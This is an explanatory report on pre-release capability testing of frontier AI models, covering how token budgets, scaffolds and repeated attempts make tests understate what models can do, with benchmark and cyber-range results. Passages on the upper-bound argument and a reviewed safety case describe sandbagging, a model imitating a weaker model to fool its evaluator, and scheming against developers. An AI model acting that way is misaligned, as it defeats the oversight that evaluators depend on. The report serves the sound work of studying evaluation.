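# Test-time improvements and the uncertainty they add to testing AI models before release

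## What testing before release can and cannot show

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities before the developer releases the model to users. The models discussed here are large general-purpose ones, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Testers look mainly for dangerous capabilities: breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or carrying out long chains of actions without human supervision. At this stage, the developer can still hold the model back or add protections.

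Developers do much of this testing themselves, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Government bodies also test models, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Independent organisations do the rest. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. How much access they will have is in dispute, and one safety researcher says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that it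 has "very narrow scopes".

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four kinds of test: question sets that software grades automatically, agent tasks in which a model has to find a hidden "flag" inside a target computer, sessions in which experts probe the model by hand, and studies that compare people using the model with people using ordinary internet search. The automated tests take a few days. The most thorough manual testing takes several weeks and may not be finished before the model is released.

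### From a score to a release decision

A test result affects a release through a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. The developer (or a government body) works out how a model could contribute to serious harm, then picks tests that stand in for the steps the model would have to complete, and ideally decides in advance which scores would mean it has crossed the threshold. A model with those scores is released only with stronger safeguards or not at all, while a model that scores lower can be released with the existing ones. AISI described having a set of tests and a pre-agreed result for every threshold as a long-term goal.

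When a model scores below the line, concluding that it is safe enough to release is an inference. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) spell out the premise behind it in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, which is that a model that does not demonstrate a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. Whether that premise holds depends on exactly what the testers measured.

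### The model and the system around it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, whose values are fixed during training. People use the weights as part of a system that also includes instructions, tools such as a command line or a web browser, a limit on computing time, and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and memory and runs it in a loop until the work is finished. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, notes that "the AI" can mean either the model alone or the whole deployed system. A new scaffold only changes the AI's inputs under the first meaning, but makes a different AI under the second.

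A test score depends on the set-up as well as the model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) writes what a test measures as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), where M is the model, π is the procedure for using it, D is the mix of tasks, I is the information the model can see, E is the environment it works in, H is the scaffold and B is the budget. Changing any term other than M may change the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about a model without details of the set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

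A model's performance can improve in two ways. Training-time improvement changes the weights, and for most commercial models only the developer can do this on a significant scale. Test-time improvement gets better results from the same weights, for instance by letting the model work longer on a problem (test-time compute is the computing it uses while working), adding tools, or generating several answers and keeping the best. Anyone with access to the model can try this at any time after release. The gains can be large. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research equating them to the gains from five to twenty times more training compute.

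Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular purpose, is hard to classify as either training or a test-time improvement, because evaluators use it for elicitation but it changes the model's weights. The broader term "post-training enhancement" covers fine-tuning as well as prompts, tools and scaffolds.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

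If an evaluator asks a model to find and exploit a flaw in a program and the model succeeds, the model has that capability, unless the test was faulty. Users can get at least the level of skill shown in the test, though some doubt remains about how well it carries over to real targets.

A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have lacked a tool, misread a badly worded instruction, refused the request, or had one unlucky run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, add that it may have run out of its compute budget partway through. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not produce the result in this set-up.

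How much a long run of failed attempts to get a harmful answer shows depends on what one wants to know. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through the case of an evaluator who sends a model 520 prompts and sees no harmful answer. The chance of this result is 0.99 to the power 520 if the model answers harmfully 1 time in 100, and 0.995 to the power 520 if it does so 1 time in 200. The ratio of the first chance to the second is about 0.07, so the result cuts the odds of the higher rate against the lower one roughly fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the result should barely change anyone's view of which rate is correct.

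These questions are about how often a behaviour occurs, whereas a threshold usually depends on whether the model can do it at all for a user who sets it up well. If a reproduced success has a 1% chance of being a false positive, it multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. When the behaviour is rare, finding no successes leaves those odds roughly unchanged, however many prompts were tried, because the tests would probably have missed the capability even if the model had it.

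Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's formula, each failed attempt to bring out a behaviour multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the probability that the testers' procedure would succeed on a dangerous model and q₀ the probability that it would succeed on a safe one. With illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1, one failed attempt divides those odds by nine. Failure can therefore be strong evidence that the behaviour is absent, but only if someone knows q₁.

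### The argument that tests cannot set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but deny that they can establish upper bounds. A model that failed a task in testing might succeed with further training, a better scaffold, or some way of interacting with it that nobody has tried yet. To show that the model cannot do the task, the evaluator has to rule out all of these, and so has to know that testing has already elicited the model's best performance. But, they write, "There are no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited."

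The argument depends on this premise, because with a reliable sign that elicitation was complete, the evaluator could stop there and report a ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues, writing two years later, warn that when a score stops rising as testers add computing time, the plateau can come from a timeout or a cap on the number of turns, and that a flat curve under one set-up does not exclude gains under another. A plateau is the most obvious candidate for such a sign, so the premise appears to have held up. It describes the methods people have and does not prove that no reliable method could exist; Barnett and Thiergart themselves confine the limit to the "current paradigm" of measuring capability from observed behaviour. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more hopeful about particular cases and treats the effectiveness of elicitation as "a messy empirical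 question".

Barnett and Thiergart also note that models can learn skills from material they are given during a task. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might therefore learn the missing skills while working, and tests of the components would not reveal this.

To assess the risk of people misusing a model, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out its abilities, even if they don't find the most it can do. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model or access to versions without safety training. This advantage shrinks against a well-funded state and largely disappears if someone steals the weights. It also doesn't help with a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, since such a model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

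Outside reviewers have since made this point about a real safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Google DeepMind had cited test results as evidence that a model lacked the awareness of its own situation and the stealth it would need to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents the counterargument that the tests were narrow and less independent of one another than their number suggested, and that behavioural tests of a model whose workings are opaque cannot by themselves give the assurance that a high-stakes release needs.

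Mahran reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of the evaluator. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and that knows how the evaluator judges, can give exactly the answers a weaker model would give. Pressing such a model harder does not help, and only an evaluator who can draw finer distinctions might catch it. The theorem assumes that the model can work out the imitation, and it covers only the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. It applies to sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test, whereas Barnett and Thiergart's argument does not depend on such a motive and applies just as well to a model that is trying its best.

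### The elicitation gap and its four sources

No one can measure the most a model could ever do, so the useful quantity is the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test got from a model and what determined users could get from it. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to finding this gap because, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out, they report an average over many tasks, while the upper end of a model's ability may show only in a few expensive trials where a person steps in to clear a CAPTCHA or restart a crashed server.

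Testers can express the gap in percentage points on a benchmark or as a change in time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. If users with better software raise that to four hours, the gap is a factor of two. A time horizon depends on the test set-up as much as any other score does.

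Testing before release can miss some of what a model can do after release. Testers cap the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that a model may use on a task, and users may allow far more. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the usual caps, average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on two benchmarks and hardly at all on three others. Testers may also make too few attempts to detect a capability. If a model completes a task once in a hundred tries, a tester who makes five will usually see only failures.

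Testers' tools and scaffolds can also be weaker than those of users. Testers often use general-purpose agent software, while users can build software for a specific task or wait for someone else to build it. AISI lists the release of new agent frameworks among the events that could justify testing a model again.

The remaining source of uncertainty is that the tested model may differ from the one people end up using. Testers may get an early version, or one whose safeguards make it refuse the dangerous tasks. NIST explains that developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed to avoid such refusals. Results from an early version can be misleading even a short time later. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of its Mythos Preview model, and the newer was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

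These sources interact. Extra tokens do little good in a scaffold that loses track of earlier work, and a tool may help only after several tries. This makes it hard to allow for each source separately, which is one reason METR (2024) suggested a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold to cover later improvements by the developer or outsiders.

A case that Barnett and Thiergart cite suggests how wide the margin might have to be. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills, includes tasks that involve exploiting buffer overflows, faults in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. In the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of them. Under a hypothetical framework with a threshold of 50%, the model would have scored well below the threshold and been released with ordinary safeguards. A separate team, Project Naptime, then ran the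 same model in a new scaffold, without changing its weights, and reached 71% with one attempt per task and 100% with several. To allow for that gain in advance, the framework would have needed a margin wide enough that a score of 5% counted as crossing the threshold.

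## How success rises with the tokens a model may spend

The token budget is the easiest part of a test to change. A tester can raise one number without changing the model, its tools or its instructions. After release, a user can do the same, which takes money but no particular skill. The budget is also the part where a tester can most easily see that a test stopped too soon, because the log shows whether the model was still working when its tokens ran out.

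### What a model does with a larger budget

An agent works in turns. In each turn, the scaffold gives the model the task and a record of everything so far, the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a command to run, and the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Because the model rereads the whole record every turn, ten turns with a 100,000-token record use a million tokens even if the model writes almost nothing new. This is how budgets reach tens of millions of tokens.

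Token figures from different studies are hard to compare directly because researchers differ in what they count. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, whereas *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* counts only the model's reasoning and answers, and allows a basic agent run 393,216 such tokens.

Suppose a model is asked to break into a server. It scans the server, picks a likely flaw and writes a program to exploit it, but the program crashes. A small token budget may end the attempt there. With more tokens, the model can read the error message, fix the program and run it again, or look for another flaw. It can also test its work before submitting it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post, reports that gains appear strongest on tasks where an agent can check its work in this way, such as programming, hacking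 and mathematics. They may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable.

Older models gained little from larger token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so the extra tokens mostly just added cost. AISI did this work with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills, and they found that models began to make better use of larger budgets in about November 2025.

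A long attempt also has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens, a fiftieth of a 10-million-token budget. Context compaction works around this limit. Once the record passes a set length (130,000 tokens in their study), the model writes a summary of the earlier turns and the scaffold replaces those turns with it. The model can then continue until the budget runs out, but it depends on its summaries for anything it did earlier. If a summary leaves out a password the model found, or an approach that already failed, the model has to discover it again.

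### From single attempts to a capability curve

McFadyen and colleagues turn a set of attempts into a curve in the following way. Let s_i be the final score of attempt i, which is 1 for a solved task, 0 for an unsolved one, or a fraction where the benchmark gives partial credit. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Then

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

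S_i(t) is the score credited to attempt i after the model has spent t tokens. It is zero until the model has spent the tokens it used to earn the attempt's score, and equals that full score from then on. The capability curve is the mean of S_i(t) over all attempts.

A model might attempt one task five times, succeeding after 1 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens in three attempts and failing in the other two. Its success rate would be 0 below 1 million tokens, then rise to 20% at 1 million, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 20 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at 5 million tokens would report 40% and could not tell which of the three unfinished attempts would have succeeded with more.

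McFadyen and colleagues give credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one, so their curve can never fall. When they counted only the first or the last answer of each attempt, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. A user who cannot recognise the right answer will therefore succeed less often than the curve shows.

A smaller problem is that low-budget scores read off long attempts may be slightly too low, which would make the gain from extra tokens look slightly too big. A model told it has 5 million tokens may finish sooner than it would if told it had many more. METR saw some models' scores rise at the very end of their budgets, after its scaffold reminded them to submit something.

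To see whether a curve is still rising where the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g_cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2),

where cap is the largest budget tested and y is the height of the curve. The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log10(2), about 0.30, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If success went from 57% to 60% between 5 million and 10 million tokens, g_cap would be about 10. They treat anything below 1 as weak remaining growth, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. The measure describes only the end of the tested range. If the next task within a model's reach takes 80 million tokens, a curve that stops at 50 million may look flat and still have further to go.

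### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The main experiment covers six models, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 line, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback from the scaffold on whether an answer was right, and five times without it. In both conditions, the model could submit more than one answer per attempt.

The tasks came from five benchmarks. TerminalBench has jobs done through a command line, SWE-Bench Pro has changes to real software, and FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam has specialist questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations that a second model grades against doctors' criteria. McFadyen and colleagues then added earlier AISI results from two hacking benchmarks. This brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only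 two of the models were tested on all seven.

They also had to find out how many tokens testers usually allow. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token limit. Where a source gave a limit in minutes or turns, they worked out how many tokens their own attempts had used by that point. The resulting range was very wide for two benchmarks. One was TerminalBench, because the time limits for its tasks run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours.

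The table gives their average gains across the six models, measured from the top of the published range. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
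| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks quite different in the last column. Its gain of 1.3 points is small next to FrontierMath's, but the budget rose by little more than a third, and at the same rate a tenfold increase would add about nine points. That estimate is rough because it comes from a short stretch of the curve, but it is consistent with g_cap, which shows all six models still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

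For FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread that McFadyen and colleagues report is nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath sample has only 12 tasks, so each is worth about eight points, and newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. For HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the models lack medical knowledge that more thinking wouldn't supply, the grader fails to reward better answers, or the scaffold is a poor fit.

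AISI's July post gives a much larger figure for software, a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The figures differ mainly because the post starts near the bottom of the published range of token limits for both benchmarks, whereas the paper starts at the top, at 7.3 million and 16 million. Most of the improvement comes between those points, so people who test software skills with the stricter published limits will miss gains that they would see almost in full with the most generous ones.

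AISI and McFadyen and colleagues probably also use different units. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 11.9 points on that benchmark between 64,000 and 5 million. If success never falls as tokens increase, the gain over part of a range cannot exceed the gain over the whole range. AISI's percentages are therefore most likely relative increases, in which a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%.

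### Why newer models gain more

A fixed budget also distorts comparisons between models. Newer models' success rates rise more steeply with tokens on AISI's short hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The τ between release date and steepness is 0.94 on the hacking tasks, 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The hacking result is convincing because it is based on ten models, but the others are based on only six, so a value of 0.60 could be due to chance.

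They then separate the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, so that one lucky success does not count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many tokens it writes before it solves them.

Reach grew on all six benchmarks that they could analyse this way. They estimate by regression that the newest model is about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a hacking task of average difficulty within reach. The difference is about 63 points on FrontierMath and only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

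Efficiency has improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the hacking tasks they could solve, and about a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, but FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam showed no clear change. The comparison is difficult partly because newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the hacking tasks that every model could solve, the newest still used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

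On a low-budget test, a more efficient model finishes more of its work before reaching the token cap, so the cap matters less. A model with greater reach can do harder tasks, but only with more tokens than the cap allows, so the test does not show the improvement. Since reach has grown more consistently than efficiency, McFadyen and colleagues expect fixed-budget tests to increasingly understate progress as models improve. This holds on average, but AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

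*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly reports that larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gain more on easy ones. Test-time compute can partly replace training compute, but cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much compute in use.

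A high token count does not show that a model has performed as well as it can. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design the layout of electronic circuits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11.2 million tokens per task. GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, used three times as many and scored 0.48. The GPT agents used few tokens on small circuits and more on large ones. Most of the agents built on downloadable models already used many tokens on small circuits, and had less room to increase their use on larger ones.

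### Hacking tasks and simulated attacks

The evidence for gains from larger budgets is strongest in hacking. AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private test sets with far larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. They found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the typical budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

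Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Equal gains therefore require larger and larger increases in the budget. If each doubling adds five points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, adds about 22 points. Adding another 22 requires raising the budget to a billion tokens.

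At the 50-million-token limit, AISI has so far paid about $10 per attempt on average, and always less than $60. An attacker interested in one target could easily afford that, but a tester has to pay it for every task, model and repeat. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it over a capability threshold. AISI and Irregular warn that they ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that they cannot fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

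Most of these tasks test one skill at a time. To see whether a model can combine many skills, AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that nobody is defending. The model has to explore the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine, and then copy data out of a protected database.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on this range and on a shorter one that simulates an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no technical skill from the person running the model. Newer models brought a larger gain. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. A 59% gain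 on 9.8 steps would mean nearly 16. The best single attempt reached step 22. On the industrial range, even the latest of these models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

AISI reports that later models have finished the company attack, with the newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model has finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen no completed attacks.

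McFadyen and colleagues found that on this range two of the five models they compared, the oldest and the newest, stopped improving before the end of the tested budget. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably run out of things it was able to do. The newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack. Because a curve can flatten for either reason, its slope needs to be read together with its height.

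### Long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI has compared the tokens that agents need with the time the same tasks take skilled people. The data cover 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks, and for each task AISI took the cheapest successful attempt by any model. The relationship is roughly a power law,

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^α,

with α between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent twice as many tokens. If it is 0.7, the agent needs about 1.6 times as many.

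AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. These steps are too steep for the fitted exponent, which implies that a one-hour task should take at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so the figures are best treated as rough orders of magnitude.

Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and the tester allows 2.5 million. A half-hour task needs 500,000, which leaves plenty for mistakes. A two-hour task needs 2 million, which leaves very little. An eight-hour task needs 8 million, so the agent can't finish it, however skilled the model is. The tester then sees successes on short tasks and failures on long ones, the same results that a model without the skill for long tasks would produce.

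Using the successful attempt with the fewest tokens helps rule out the alternative explanation that agents simply waste more tokens on longer tasks. It also limits the data to tasks that some model has solved, and unsolved tasks might need far more tokens. AISI has tested the relationship only in software and hacking, and individual tasks scatter widely around the line. Estimates of human time are also uncertain, since AISI puts The Last Ones at 14 hours in the cyber-range study and about 20 hours in the July post.

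In MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. Earlier models could not get that far, according to AISI's July post.

### What the budget does to time horizons

A time horizon is especially sensitive to this problem because it depends on where a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate the horizon by fitting a smooth curve to the model's success rate at each task length and finding the length at which the curve crosses a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the cap makes the model fail long tasks it would otherwise complete, the curve drops at a shorter task length, which shortens the estimated horizon.

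AISI has results for hacking tasks at two token budgets, 2.5 million for models going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50 million for harder tasks and recent models. In its July post, AISI estimates how the time horizon depends on the budget, counting an attempt as a success only if the model finished within that budget. For the most capable models, the 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

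A budget 20 times larger gave a horizon about seven times longer. If tokens were the only limit, the power law would predict a horizon 20 to 70 times longer. The cap therefore explains a good part of the failures on long tasks, but the models must also have failed for other reasons, such as lacking the skill or being too inconsistent to succeed four times out of five.

Measured progress is also faster when models may spend more tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that the 80% horizon in hacking was doubling every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The doubling times are 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Using the middle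 of each range, six months of progress would multiply the horizon by about 16 at the larger budget and about five at the smaller. Forecasts of when models will reach a threshold therefore depend heavily on the token budget used to measure the trend.

These estimates are less reliable than the finding that horizons grow with the budget. Evaluators need tasks on which a model often fails to estimate its horizon, and AISI's hacking tasks are becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's researchers said that without the cap, success rates would be too high for a reliable horizon. The 14-hour figure and the 60% steeper trend both depend on results from the longest tasks, few of which are still hard enough. METR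 has the same problem with its software tasks and calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

### Where more tokens stop helping

METR's tests are the main evidence that larger token budgets may add little. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used. The model made productive use of them, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million, and METR concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to gain from larger budgets. AISI and Irregular cite METR's results when they caution that scaling may not hold for all software tasks. The nearly flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens also supports this.

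This may be consistent with the results from hacking. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. If an agent uses about a million tokens on a task that takes a human an hour, 5 million tokens cover most of the tasks the model had a fair chance of solving, and the rest of the budget goes on tasks beyond its ability. If so, the curve should flatten at a higher number of tokens as models become able to do longer tasks, and a budget that was generous in late 2025 may be too small now. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

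The scaffold may also have limited the model's performance. METR tried two other scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and a simple one with automatic compaction, and both appeared to do worse than its usual one. But METR had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold, and it could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks.

METR's staff are less sure about the general case. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr and METR colleagues write that it is "currently unclear to us at METR what the limits of token scaling are." They had expected progress on a set of machine-learning research tasks to level off quickly. It usually did within a single attempt, but it never levelled off with more and more attempts.

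A curve is sometimes flat because the model stopped before reaching its limit. In PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to have better results. McFadyen and colleagues found that, without feedback, between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting much the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts used all their tokens. When a model stops early, a tester who raises the limit learns little about what it would do if something, perhaps a better scaffold, kept it working.

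Using more tokens does not always help either. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) compares two agents that train other models, a basic one and one that draws on past experience and uses roughly two to nine times as many tokens. The extra tokens helped, mostly early on, when the model being trained had to do school mathematics or simple programming. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, the agent used 14 million more tokens for one more correct answer, which could have been luck. It had settled on a strategy at the start and used the additional tokens to refine it, but the task needed a different strategy.

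MIRI's analysis also shows a plateau in every period of model releases it covers. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks four agent systems on four benchmarks as they spend from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems keep improving over the whole range, but at a falling rate. The paper scores their solutions with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

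Suppose one person makes n independent attempts and another makes m, and each attempt is equally likely to be the best. The odds that the best attempt is one of the n are n to m. Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, or 400 points. At small budgets, several of the systems gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase within one continuous session, because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less than 400 points, so starting again was a better use of the tokens than continuing.

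## Repeated attempts, feedback and many users

Starting again also gives luck more chances. A language model picks each token partly at random, so several attempts at the same task can go in quite different directions even if nothing in the set-up changes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

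Researchers usually call this pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, was an early study of using test-time compute this way.

If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a particular server on each attempt, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no success 82% of the time (0.98^10). Users who together make a hundred attempts after release will succeed at least once 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100). The tester and the users have the same model, tools and token budget per attempt, so the difference comes entirely from the number of attempts.

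### What a run of failures rules out

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, where p is the success rate per attempt, and this drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. With five attempts, the number McFadyen and colleagues made per task in each condition, the limit is 45%.

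For larger n the limit is close to 3/n. A tester needs 149 failures in a row to bring it below 2%, which would cost about $1,500 per task and model at the roughly $10 that AISI has paid for a long hacking attempt. Even that isn't enough to rule out success by a persistent user. To be 95% confident that a user's hundred attempts are more likely to all fail than to succeed at least once, the tester has to show that p is below 0.7%, which takes more than 430 failures in a row. In general, the tester needs over four times as many attempts as the user to reach this level of confidence.

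### When attempts are not alike

These figures assume that attempts are independent and have the same p. However, attempts in one set-up tend to fail for the same reasons. A model that misunderstands how the server works may make the same mistake a hundred times, in which case the hundred attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. But a user who studies the failures and changes the approach can do better than the formula predicts, because p rises over successive attempts.

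On a benchmark, p also varies between tasks, so putting the average p into 1 − (1 − p)^k overstates how many tasks repeated attempts will solve. If a model has a 2% chance on every task, a hundred attempts at each will solve 87% of them. If it always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest, its average is also 2%, but extra attempts add nothing. Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this variation by fitting a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) to the success rates on individual tasks and averaging the formula over it. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 4.9 has a mean of 2% but puts most tasks close to zero, and a hundred attempts per task would then solve about 27% of them.

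Variation has the opposite effect when many people pursue the same goal in different ways. If attempt i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Suppose 99 ways of asking for something never work and one works 90% of the time. The chance that somebody succeeds is 90%, compared with about 60% if all hundred had the average chance of 0.9%.

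### Recognising the right answer

Users benefit from a rare success only if they can tell it from the failures. With majority voting, the user collects many answers and keeps the most common one. This takes no expertise, but the right answer has to be more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the vote will almost always be right given enough attempts. If it is right 2% of the time and makes one particular mistake 10% of the time, more attempts make that mistake more likely to win. So voting can make a skill more reliable, but it can't pick out a rare success. It also requires answers that can be compared directly, and McFadyen and colleagues avoided it because many of their tasks end in an altered computer system or a long structured output.

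Best-of-n selection can find a rare success. The user generates n answers, and a person or another model picks the best. The result depends on how well the selector judges. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that models trained as verifiers often overfit and require a lot of computing power.

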